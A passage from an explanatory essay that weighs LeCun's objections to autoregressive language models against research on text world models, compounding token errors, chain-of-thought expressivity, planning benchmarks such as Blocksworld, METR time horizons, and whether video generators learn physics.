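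The scores of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were leading models in 2025, probably understate what they can predict. Without examples, GPT-5 scored only 13% on SciWorld, less than the much weaker GPT-4o mini. Three examples raised its score to 49%, probably by showing it how the program words its replies, since so few examples could hardly teach it much science. The small model's near-perfect scores, by contrast, came from training on tens of thousands of recorded episodes in each environment. For ALFWorld and SciWorld, it also received a full description of the starting state. It was much less accurate in WebShop, where the result of a search depends on a large and varied stock of products.

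So the method used to train language models can also produce models that accurately predict the effects of actions in rule-governed text worlds. Pretraining on general text gives a model at best part of this ability, which examples or further training can improve. These results don't show that a model can predict how a real cup will slide across a wet table, because the household in ALFWorld contains only the physics its programmers put in.

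### How coherent a model has to be

People's mental maps are inconsistent too, so an impossible drawing of a city does not prove that whoever drew it has no model of the city. Many Americans would guess that Reno is east of San Diego, because Nevada is east of California, but Reno is further west. People who have lived in a city for years often draw its curved streets as straight lines and show streets meeting at right angles when they don't.

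This is a good reply to the map of Manhattan drawn by Vafa and colleagues, but not to their detour test. Someone with a distorted map can usually get around a closed road, partly because they can see the streets as they go. The networks couldn't see the streets, but a network that had learned them well would not have needed to. Recovery from disruptions is therefore a better test of a world model than the neatness of the implied map.

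Networks trained only to predict tokens can form models of a hidden state and use them, as the experiments with edited Othello boards show. This refutes the absolute version of LeCun's third premise, but not his usual claim that such models are unreliable. The models researchers have found are partial and tied to particular tasks, as Li and colleagues expected of general-purpose systems, and they can fail when the task changes slightly.

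The contrast between random and expert data may also matter for models trained on human text. Most of that text resembles the championship games more than the random ones, because recipes, manuals and directions mainly describe what to do when things go right. Agents trained by reinforcement learning make many more kinds of mistakes and observe the results, but only in environments their developers have built.

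## Whether errors must compound in token-by-token generation

Even a network with a good world model could give bad answers if its method of generating text introduced errors. LeCun's formula for accumulating errors implies that generating one token at a time does this. The formula is P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ, where n is the number of tokens in the answer and e is the chance that any one token leaves the set of correct answers. If e is 1%, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer 0.004% of the time. If a model gets half of its 10,000-token programs right, either its e is about 0.007% or the formula doesn't describe it.

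### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that every token has the same chance of error, that errors are independent, and that an answer can't become right again after going wrong.

Whether errors are independent makes a large difference to the chance of a correct answer. Suppose a model misunderstands one question in 100 and gets every token of that answer wrong, but makes no other mistakes. Its error rate per token is 1%, yet 99% of its answers are correct at any length. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that dependence between errors can make the chance of success much higher or much lower than the formula predicts.

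A more general version lets the error rate vary. If e[t] is the chance that token t goes wrong when all earlier tokens were right, then

P(correct) = (1 − e[1]) × (1 − e[2]) × … × (1 − e[n]).

The chance that an answer is correct shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer if e[t], the error rate at token t, never falls below some fixed level above zero, but not if e[t] falls fast enough. For example, if e[t] started at 1% and fell in proportion to 1/t², over 98% of answers would be correct at any length.

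The assumption that errors are permanent comes from how LeCun pictures the problem. His 2024 slides show a tree of all possible token sequences with a smaller tree of correct answers inside it, and a sequence that leaves the smaller tree can't return. But whether a wrong token leaves that tree depends on what counts as a correct answer. If a model writes "7 × 8 = 54. No, it's 56", most people would accept the answer. By that standard the sequence never left the tree, and e should count only mistakes that no continuation could correct. Such mistakes are rare in an essay, but an agent may make one by deleting the wrong file.

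### Repairing errors

A simple model shows how much recovery matters. Suppose that at each step, a sound answer has a 1% chance of becoming faulty and a faulty one has a 20% chance of being sound again. In the long run, the two kinds of change balance. If c is the share of answers that are sound, then

0.01 × c = 0.2 × (1 − c),

so c = 0.2/0.21, or about 95%. The share settles near this level within 20 steps and stays there, however long the answer gets.

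Some faults become permanent. If each step with an unrepaired fault also carries a 0.2% chance of permanent failure, the chance of success again declines exponentially, but the chance of avoiding permanent failure takes about 7,300 steps to fall to half. Without any repair, a 1% error rate brings the chance of success below half after 69 steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses a similar model and concludes that long-run survival depends mainly on how often the system detects and repairs its errors.

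Systems tested so far recovered from a smaller share of their errors than the one in this example, which has a 20% chance of repairing a fault at every step and so eventually repairs nearly all of them. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents recovered without help from 66 of 201 errors on web tasks (33%), taking a median of three steps. *ReflectPO* (2026) found that a small model, Qwen3-8B, later corrected only 19% of its wrong steps. It corrected all its errors in 14% of the runs that contained errors.

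Errors also tend to follow one another. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in software engineering, 40.4% of the steps after a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.0% of the steps after a right one. Harder tasks may explain part of this difference, since they produce more errors throughout. These rates imply that about 95% of steps would be right in the long run, but the work could still be unsound after many of those steps, because an agent can take a sensible step while an earlier mistake remains in place. The same study found that agents usually fail to recover from their first mistake and rarely notice it.

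Errors can compound in LeCun's own design too. His world model predicts each state in a plan from the one it has just predicted, so small errors can grow over a long plan. His remedy is to replan along the way from new observations, which an agent built on a language model can also do. So compounding alone isn't a reason to prefer predicting abstract states over predicting tokens.

### What theory says about imitation

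Pretraining is a form of imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert from recorded examples. Researchers have seen errors compound in self-driving cars trained this way. A car trained only on good driving drifts slightly towards the kerb, reaches a position the expert was never in, and drifts further. In the standard analysis, if every step earns a reward, the gap between the expert's total reward and the learner's can grow with the square of the number of steps, H.

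Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this is too pessimistic for the loss that language models minimise. When the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most the order of

R · log|Π| / n,

where R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of candidate models and n is here the number of recorded examples. H does not appear. The result requires one of the candidates to match the expert exactly. R must also not grow with length, as when a whole answer receives a single mark, and the same network has to choose every step.

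The overall error doesn't depend on length because the token losses add up to the negative log probability of the whole sequence, so training fits entire answers. Longer examples also contain more evidence, which reduces the error per token. Under these conditions, LeCun's e, the probability of an error at each token, isn't constant, so the chance of a correct answer can't be calculated by raising a fixed 1 − e to the power of the answer's length.

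In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the gap between the learner and the expert did not grow with the length of the task. The gap was also largely independent of length in a simplified test of text generation, though they call those results more nuanced. The theorem guarantees only that the learner does about as well as the expert. If the people who wrote the training text often made mistakes in long proofs, a perfect imitator would too.

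Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, examine what happens when no candidate matches the expert exactly. They compare the model's distribution over whole answers, P, with the expert's, Q, using the squared Hellinger distance,

D² = ∫(√dP − √dQ)²,

which is zero if the distributions are identical. In some cases, the best candidate is within ε² of the expert, but next-token training chooses one whose distance is at least of the order of

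min(1, ε²H).

A mismatch too small to matter in a short answer can therefore ruin a long one. Switching to a different loss that is still added up token by token doesn't remove the problem, because in the worst case any such loss amplifies the mismatch at least in proportion to length. Rohatgi and colleagues identify a method that avoids this, but it requires impractical amounts of computation.

Real language models are almost certainly in the second situation, because a finite network is very unlikely to reproduce exactly the process behind all the text on the internet. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest limited capacity as a source of mismatch, but their result concerns the worst case and doesn't measure how large the mismatch is in practice. Both theorems are also about imitation, whereas reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, so the model can learn what to do after its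 mistakes.

*Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Liao, 2026) presents a theorem closer to LeCun's conclusion. It states that a model's tendency towards the correct conclusion decays exponentially as its reasoning gets longer. The proof assumes that every step shrinks the difference between correct and incorrect reasoning by at least a fixed factor. Liao acknowledges that this is an idealisation and does not derive it. Exponential decay follows directly from this assumption, so the theorem adds little support to LeCun's argument.

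### Measured errors in long answers

*LongProc* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on tasks that require following a given procedure to produce up to about 8,000 tokens. One task is to trace a route through cities that each have only one onward connection. GPT-4o correctly traced 98% of the routes that took about 500 tokens to write out. If its error rate per token had stayed constant, it would have traced about 92% of those that took 2,000 tokens, but it traced 77%.

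Ye and colleagues checked for this pattern by plotting the logarithm of accuracy against length, which gives a straight line if the error rate is constant. Accuracy generally fell faster than the line, though Gemini 1.5 Pro's roughly followed it on two tasks. So the formula often overestimated the accuracy of these models, which date from 2024 and early 2025.

Earlier mistakes don't fully explain the decline. Ye and colleagues also split the correct output into quarters, gave the models the quarters up to a given point, and asked them to continue. The models still did worse on later quarters, so length itself made the task harder.

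Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the effect of task length from that of past mistakes. They gave models a list of words, each with a number. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The prompt contained the plan and all the necessary knowledge. Qwen3-32B, answering without intermediate reasoning, was almost always right on the first turn, but within 15 turns its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50%. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have been 86% after 15 turns.

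The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors. When this history contained no errors, the largest models, with over 200 billion parameters, were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more errors the researchers inserted, the worse the models did, and making the models larger did not prevent this. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a network trained to continue text treats a history full of mistakes as a pattern to continue. The effect is worse than LeCun's formula implies, because one error makes the next more likely.

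The effect disappeared in Qwen3's reasoning models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right result instead of the most likely continuation. They also worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers, and deleting the history helped the other models too. Telling a model to check its work did not fully solve the problem. Sinha and colleagues also found the effect in agents on more realistic tasks, such as online shopping, so it isn't limited to arithmetic.

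Reasoning also greatly increased how many additions a model could do in a single turn. Without it, even the very large DeepSeek-V3 could not do more than six. GPT-5 reached 2,176 with reasoning, at an accuracy of at least 80%, and Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432. If GPT-5's errors were independent and permanent, it would have made about one per 10,000 additions. A chain of thought adds computation as well as a chance to correct mistakes, so this test doesn't show how much of the gain came from correction.

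### A few decisive tokens

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that reliability should fall more slowly than LeCun's formula predicts, because most tokens are easy. Once a model has written "the United States of", the next word is hardly in doubt. They therefore give separate error rates to k key tokens, which depend on distant context or on knowledge, and to the rest:

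P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

One study found that about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. If only those tokens can go wrong, each with a 1% chance, a 1,000-token answer has a 40% chance of being correct, compared with 0.004% if every token can go wrong. But if the share stays at 9% in longer answers, the chance of a correct answer still falls exponentially with length, reaching 0.01% at 10,000 tokens.

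Arbuzov and colleagues' case for slower-than-exponential decay requires k, the number of key tokens, to grow more slowly than the length of the answer. If k were the square root of n, a 10,000-token answer would have 100 key tokens and a 37% chance of being correct. They infer such slow growth partly from a method that discards 99% of a model's stored context with little loss of accuracy. This is weak evidence, because the amount of context a model needs to keep isn't the same as the number of decisions it has to get right. They describe their work as a synthesis and have not fitted the formula to measurements of all its terms. A long proof or program may well need new decisions at a steady rate.

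### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a language model to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Their system, MAKER, completed it without a mistake using GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model.

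MAKER works as follows:

1. A program gives the model a strategy, the present position of the disks and the previous move, and asks for only the next move and the resulting position.
2. The program discards replies that are too long or in the wrong format, because these are often signs of confused reasoning.
3. It asks again until one reply is three votes ahead of every other.
4. It passes the winning position to a new call of the model, which doesn't see the earlier exchanges.

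If each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes agree on the same alternative, the correct reply wins by a margin of k votes with probability

1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ].

With an error rate of one in 1,000 and a margin of k = 3, the vote picks a wrong answer about once in a billion steps. The whole task then succeeds 99.9% of the time, whereas without voting it would almost never succeed. The margin needed for a given reliability grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

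Voting helps only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. In two runs on a sample of 10,000 steps, the model never got the same step wrong in both, but one step in the full task needed 18 rounds of voting. Voting also works better when each vote covers a single step. Two long sequences of moves seldom match exactly, so the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of steps per vote. Sinha and colleagues similarly found that a majority vote on final answers helped only slightly.

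LeCun accepts in his slides that a major redesign could fix the problem. MAKER corrects errors without redesigning the network, which still generates tokens one at a time. But the corrections come from the surrounding program, and the puzzle is unusually suited to this method, since few real projects divide so neatly into steps. Each step has one right answer, the current position sums up everything that has happened, and the researchers supplied the strategy.

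### METR's time horizons

The same assumptions that make LeCun's formula discouraging also have an encouraging consequence. If each step succeeds with probability p, Sinha and colleagues calculate that a model can complete

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps with an overall success rate of s. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% increases the length that a model completes half the time from 69 steps to 693. Small improvements per step can therefore make much longer tasks possible, even though success still approaches zero for tasks of unlimited length.

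METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures task length by the time a skilled person needs. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time, and its 80% horizon is defined in the same way. If agents failed at a constant rate per minute of task length, the ratio of the two would be

ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32.

On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. If it failed at a constant rate per minute, its 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes. The model was therefore less reliable on short tasks than its record on long ones would suggest. Taken at face value, this means the failure rate per minute falls as tasks get longer, the opposite of what LongProc found.

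A mix of easy and hard tasks could produce the same result. Suppose the model's failure rate is constant within each task, but 40% of tasks are hard, with one failure per 42 minutes on average, and the other 60% are easy, with one per 26 hours. As task length increases, the overall success rate falls quickly at first, because the model starts failing the hard tasks, and more slowly once it fails nearly all of them. It is 80% at 27 minutes and 50% at 4 hours 49 minutes, the same figures METR reported. The two horizons are therefore not enough to determine whether the failure rate is constant within a task. To find out, researchers would need to lengthen the same task without making its steps harder, as Sinha and colleagues did.

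METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, used a newer set of tasks and put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. The agents tested could run code and revise their work, so longer horizons could come from fewer errors, better repair or both.

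## Whether fixed computation per token rules out reasoning and planning

In his 2024 slides, LeCun also objects that autoregressive models, which generate text token by token, have "a constant number of computational steps between input and output" and that "they can't plan their answer". Both objections would apply even to a model whose errors never accumulated.

A transformer with 80 layers passes every token through all 80, whether the question is what 2 + 2 makes or whether a 50-digit number is prime. The amount of arithmetic per token grows with the length of the text, because each layer also draws on earlier tokens, but the number of sequential steps stays the same. A model that answers at once therefore can't work longer on a harder question, as a person can.

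Contrary to the objection about planning, nothing in the architecture forces the model to commit to its first word before it has worked out the rest. Shai and colleagues found that small transformers represented information they would need only at a later token. Any such preparation still has to fit into the fixed number of layers.

### Tracking a series of swaps

Five cups sit in a row, with a coin under cup 1. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then those in positions 3 and 5. The coin moves to position 3 and then to position 5. If the same two swaps happen in the opposite order, the coin ends up at position 3, so you have to take the order into account to find it. A light switch is easier, because its final state depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even, and you can count the flips in any order.

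Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, prove that a transformer that answers without intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by circuits with a fixed number of layers, where each gate checks whether enough of its inputs are on. The circuit for a longer input can have more gates per layer, but not more layers. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that this limit comes from the same parallelism that lets developers train transformers at enormous scale.

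Computer scientists widely believe, but haven't proved, that tracking swaps of five objects lies outside TC⁰. According to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), researchers use this problem as a standard test because they can convert any other state-tracking problem in its class into it. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that following a chess game is equally hard if each move is written as a pair of squares. In the paper's experiments, transformers with a fixed number of layers didn't learn to track rearrangements of five objects. A recurrent network, which updates a stored state after each item, needed only one layer.

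The theorem applies only to sufficiently long inputs, so its practical importance depends on how long they have to be. One shortcut is to merge each pair of neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement, then keep merging the results in pairs until one remains. For 1,024 swaps, this takes ten rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that the number of layers a transformer needs for such problems grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. They calculate that 32 layers are enough for inputs of 107 tokens and 80 layers for 440,000, so each doubling of the input requires only about four more layers. They also trained transformers on such problems, and the depth at which training succeeded closely matched the theory.

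So the limit on computation per token hardly matters for tracking state in texts of ordinary length, at least for a model as deep as the largest ones. It matters more for harder problems, such as solving systems of linear equations. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2022 list of problems that transformers can't solve exactly also includes planning. But no known method solves every planning problem quickly, and LeCun's design wouldn't either.

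### How many written steps are enough

The 2022 proof doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output. Such a model can write down the order of the cups after each swap, so it needs only a small calculation to get each new line from the one before. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains that without intermediate steps, a transformer's number of layers limits how many computations it can do in sequence, but that writing out T steps lets it do T.

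The table shows how the power of a transformer grows with the number of steps it may write, for an input of n tokens. It combines results from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) and a survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026). The exact results depend on assumptions about attention and numerical precision.

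| Steps, in proportion to | If n = 1,000 | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| No steps | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| log n | about 10 | Little or nothing more |
| n | 1,000 | Every problem that needs only a fixed amount of memory, including the swaps |
| n² | 1,000,000 | Also whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | varies | Exactly the problems that computers can solve in polynomial time |
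| Unlimited | no limit | Anything a computer can compute |

The last two rows rely on showing that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine moves along a tape, reading and changing one symbol at a time. The transformer writes a record of each step, and works out which symbol the machine is reading now as follows:

1. It adds up all the past moves to find the machine's present position.
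2. It finds the most recent step at which the machine was in that position.
3. It reads the symbol that the machine wrote there.

LeCun's complaint about a constant number of steps is therefore true of a single token but not of a whole answer. However, writing out more steps can require a lot of computation. A large model would take a long time to write a million steps for a 1,000-token question.

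### Whether training finds the solutions

These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. Kolaitis and Sengupta call it a central challenge to relate such results to the behaviour of trained models.

Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, study whether a transformer trained on short chains of thought will also produce correct longer ones. Assuming an idealised training procedure, a fixed vocabulary and standard ways of encoding a token's position, they prove that success on longer chains is guaranteed only for problems in TC⁰, the class that chains of thought were supposed to let transformers go beyond.

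The difficulty comes from copying arbitrary text and from finding the latest value of something that has changed several times. Kraus and colleagues avoid both operations by changing the format of the steps. They label each item with a unique "signpost" token and record changes instead of values. Suppose a variable starts at 0 and the record contains three changes to 1 and two changes back to 0. Its value is now 1, and the network can compute this by counting the changes, without finding the latest entry.

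They tested these formats on small transformers with 25 million parameters, trained on sequences of up to 30 tokens. With signposts, the networks could track rearrangements of five objects in sequences up to 1.7 times as long as those in training, and recording changes improved the results further. When asked whether a string had an even number of 1s, networks that recorded changes still worked at twice the training length, while those with an ordinary chain of thought failed. Adding signposts to the prompt also generally helped existing language models, including Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters.

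The theorem works better as an explanation of why chains of thought often break down on longer problems than as a limit on what language models can do. Its strongest positive result requires an unlimited supply of signposts, but a finite supply is enough for a real model because it reads only a limited amount of text at once. A model can also number its own lines, and reinforcement learning can reward it for doing so.

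World models can have these difficulties too. *Debugging code world models* (2026) studies world models that predict how a program's state changes as it runs. These networks use the same attention mechanism as language models, so the researchers test them on programs that rearrange the values of five variables. A JEPA's predictor also performs a fixed amount of computation for each state it predicts. In LeCun's design, harder problems get more computation because the planner runs the world model repeatedly, much as a reasoning model runs its network repeatedly to write a chain of thought.

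### Block-stacking and other planning tests

As evidence that language models can't plan, LeCun's slides cite tests by Valmeekam and colleagues that include Blocksworld, a classic problem in which a planner rearranges stacks of lettered blocks into a required pattern. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) explains that the planner can pick up, put down, stack or unstack a block, but can hold only one at a time and can't move a block that has another on top. The paper also repeats the early finding that ordinary language models reliably fail with more than a few blocks, even when they use a chain of thought.

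That finding no longer holds for the leading models. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new tasks of eight kinds, including Blocksworld, deliveries and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Blocksworld tasks in PlanBench, the usual test set, have at most five blocks and can be solved in 16 steps or fewer. The new ones have up to 477 blocks, and some need plans of over 1,000 steps. The language models could not use tools, and a program checked every plan. The researchers compared them with three classical planners, which are programs that search for a plan using an exact description of what each action does. They also replaced meaningful names, such as "truck" and "drive", with random strings to test whether the models relied on them.

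| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

Several of the models' valid plans had over 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4.1 mainly to training for problems that require reasoning.

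The models may have seen similar puzzles in training. Gemini's chain of thought showed that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of task despite the random names. But in the four kinds it never recognised, it had solved 141 tasks with the original names, and the random names reduced that number by only seven, so familiarity doesn't explain most of its success.

A better objection is that some of these tasks can be solved by following a recipe. In Blocksworld, Gemini often moved every block to the table and then built the required stacks from scratch, which always works and doesn't require comparing alternatives. The models did best where the same actions recur. In Sokoban, where one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, the best planner for each task beat Gemini by 22 tasks to 15. Floortile is an exception to this pattern, because Gemini won 25 to 21 even though robots can trap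 themselves behind tiles they have painted.

Results on PlanBench itself vary between models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compares language models working alone with a system in which they use PDDL, a formal language for describing planning problems. On four sets of tasks, including a disguised version of Blocksworld, Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% either way. GPT-5 mini averaged 76.6% alone and 91.6% with the system. GPT-5.4 solved every task in three of the four sets with the system, but did much worse alone. Some language models can therefore plan well on these tasks without help, but others still benefit from a formal description.

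### Does generating and selecting count?

Chess and Go programs use one component to propose moves and another to evaluate them. LeCun and Manyika compare them with language models that generate many answers for a second network to judge. LeCun raises two objections that need separate answers. He says that these systems are no longer "pure" language models, and that they should search abstract representations instead of tokens.

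Whether such a system is still a language model depends partly on the definition. If a pure language model is defined as one that doesn't search, no evidence could show that one does. But LeCun's 2024 slides criticized autoregressive models, and a reasoning model is autoregressive even if it writes several attempts before its answer. Corrêa and colleagues' results are therefore evidence against the claim that autoregressive models can't plan, though not against the narrower claim that they can't plan when they answer immediately.

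LeCun's preference for search in an abstract space is more interesting because experiments could test it. Classical planners provide some support. They typically solved tasks within seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gigabytes of graphics-processor memory to run. Searching through states can therefore use far fewer computing resources than reasoning in text. But people wrote the planners' world models by hand, whereas LeCun proposes that the system learn its own.

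*PlanU* (2025) compares methods that use the same language models, so the planning method is the main difference. It tested three small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on Blocksworld. Plain chain of thought did worst. Tree of Thoughts, which explores and rates alternative lines of reasoning, did better. RAP, which uses the language model to predict the outcome of each action and searches over those outcomes, did better still, and PlanU's own method, designed for uncertain outcomes, did best. This order suggests that predicting states helps a search, as LeCun would expect. However, RAP used the language model itself as its world model, and the predicted states were still in words. Showing that one method is more efficient would also require giving each the same amount of computation.

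Some theoretical results also favour reasoning in internal states over reasoning in writing. A looped transformer passes its internal activity through the same layers several times before it produces a token. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 paper shows that the number of loops needed to track swaps grows with the logarithm of the input's length, whereas the number of written steps has to grow faster. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that looped transformers can perform any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds. These results don't necessarily favour LeCun's architecture, because a language model can contain loops too.

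The advantage of optimising in a continuous space probably depends on the task. A robot can move its arm slightly further to the left and predict whether that brings it closer to a cup, so small adjustments can improve a plan. Stacking block A on block B can't be adjusted gradually, so LeCun's own design would have to search a tree of separate actions. Researchers could test his claim directly by training a world model and a language model on records of the same tasks, giving both the same computing budget, and comparing how often their plans succeed as the tasks get longer.

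## Whether video models learn physics or surface statistics

A planner can adjust the path of a robot's arm only if it has a model that predicts where the arm and the cup will go. LeCun expects networks to learn such a model largely from video, but without generating it. In his 2024 slides, he writes that "Generative Architectures DO NOT Work for Images". Many developers of video generators believe the opposite. In February 2024, OpenAI introduced Sora, which generates short videos, in a report titled *Video Generation Models as World Simulators*. According to *A Survey* (2025), the report presented such models as potential engines for simulating the physical world. The reasoning, similar to Sutskever's argument about text, is that a network has to learn how objects move to predict how a video continues.

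### Blurry averages and sharp guesses

A grey picture of 128 by 128 pixels, each with 256 possible shades, can take 256¹⁶³⁸⁴ forms, a number with over 39,000 digits. No network can output a separate probability for each of them, as a language model does for the tokens in its vocabulary. Developers can instead train a network to output a single frame and penalise the squared difference between that frame and the real one. This produces the blurry average LeCun complains about. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, and a certain pixel will be white (1) if it rolls left and black (0) if it rolls right. If the network predicts the shade p, its expected error is

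½(1 − p)² + ½p²,

which is lowest when p = ½. Grey gives an expected error of ¼, while committing to white or black gives ½. So the network draws two faint balls, one on each side, although there is only ever one.

Modern generators avoid this. Some turn frames into tokens and predict the tokens one at a time. Multiplying the tokens' probabilities gives the probability of the whole frame, so the network doesn't have to list all possible frames, just as a language model doesn't have to list all possible sentences. Sora and most of its rivals use diffusion instead. In training, developers add noise to real examples, and the network learns how to change a noisy example to bring it closer to the original. To generate a video, the network starts from pure noise and makes many such changes until it reaches one sharp, plausible result. The ball might roll left in one video and right in another.

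Blurriness is therefore no longer a good objection to video generators. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun makes the more careful claim that nobody can represent a *useful* distribution over frames. A generator has to fill in every detail, including those the earlier frames don't determine.

Even the contrast between pixels and representations is less sharp than it sounds, because Sora predicts representations too. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) explains that Sora's design first compresses the video and then runs diffusion on the compressed version. Sora's representations have to keep enough detail to reconstruct the video, whereas those of a JEPA don't.

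### A dropped bottle

In his Paris talk, The Next Web reports, LeCun used the example of a dropped bottle. Everyone knows that it will fall and may splash, but nobody can predict each droplet. Suppose a camera films someone letting go of an open bottle of water a metre above the floor. The bottle lands after about 0.45 seconds, or 14 frames at 30 frames a second. Let x be the frames up to the release and y the frames that follow. A JEPA trains on this video as follows:

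1. An encoder turns x into a representation, s(x).
2. An encoder turns y into a representation, s(y).
3. A predictor estimates the second representation from the first, ŝ(y) = Pred(s(x), z), where z stands for what x doesn't reveal, such as whether the bottle will break.
4. Training adjusts the networks to reduce the error ‖ŝ(y) − s(y)‖².

If s(y) included the positions of all the droplets, the predictor would keep getting them wrong. The encoder can reduce this error by leaving the droplets out while keeping the bottle's fall, which x contains enough information to predict. A generator trained on the same video has to draw the droplets somewhere.

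The encoder could also reduce the error to zero by producing the same output for every video, whether or not it shows a bottle. In his slides, LeCun tries to prevent this by adding terms to the training objective that reward representations for carrying as much information as possible about x and y. Another term limits the information in z, which could otherwise contain the answer. One method, VICReg, requires each number in the representation to vary from input to input, which rules out a constant output, and discourages the numbers from duplicating one another. Another method, distillation, trains one copy of the encoder to match a second copy whose parameters change more slowly. LeCun lists "we don't completely understand why it works" as a disadvantage of distillation.

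Unpredictable details can still be important. When a glass bottle shatters, nobody can predict where the pieces will land, but a person in bare feet needs to know. A robot can look at the floor afterwards, but if its encoder has learned to ignore unpredictable details, it may not represent the pieces even when they are in view. The terms in the training objective that reward information should counteract this, though only experiments can show how well.

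### Balls that turn into squares

To test whether video generators learn physical laws, Kang and colleagues trained them on videos of a simulated two-dimensional world, where the correct outcome is known exactly. The videos showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a thrown ball falling. They trained models of 22 million to 310 million parameters on 30,000 to 3 million videos of each kind. They then gave each model the first three frames of a new video and compared the balls' speeds in its continuation with the correct speeds.

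For a ball moving at constant speed, the largest model's average error was 0.012 when the ball's speed and size were within the range covered in training. That is close to the 0.010 that the measuring method introduced. Outside the range, the error was 0.427, over 35 times as large. More training data didn't reliably reduce the error outside the range. A medium-sized model had an error of 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

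Further experiments suggest that the models were imitating the most similar training videos. When Kang and colleagues trained them only on very slow and very fast balls, a ball that started at medium speed tended to slow down or speed up until it resembled one group or the other. When the training videos showed fast balls moving in both directions, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction for no reason. The models did much better when the missing range of speeds was narrow, so they could fill small gaps between examples but not go beyond them.

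The researchers also tested which features the models used to match a new video to old ones. In all 1,400 test cases, a model trained on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a blue square, or a red square into a red ball. Similar experiments showed that colour took priority over size, size over speed, and speed over shape. These outputs were in one sense consistent with the training data, where every blue object was square and every red one was a ball. But no object in that data ever changed shape, and a model that understood objects would have relied on this regularity instead.

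The models did better at combining familiar things in new ways. In a more complex simulation, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which allowed 70 combinations. Kang and colleagues asked people to judge videos that the models generated for combinations missing from the training data. People judged 67% of the largest model's videos physically implausible when it had trained on six combinations, 18% when it had trained on 30, and 10% when it had trained on 60. Kang and colleagues conclude that developers should increase the variety of the data and not just its volume. However, the number of training videos also rose from 600,000 to 6 million, so this experiment doesn't separate the effects of variety and volume.

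These results count against the idea that scale alone turns a video generator into a simulator. They resemble the orbit experiment by Vafa and colleagues, in which a network predicted planets' paths accurately without learning Newton's law. But they are weak evidence for LeCun's alternative, because Kang and colleagues tested only generators. A JEPA trained on the same balls might also fail at unfamiliar speeds. And if a ball is wider than a gap by less than a pixel, neither model could tell from the video whether it will fit through.

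### Dominoes and a rubber duck

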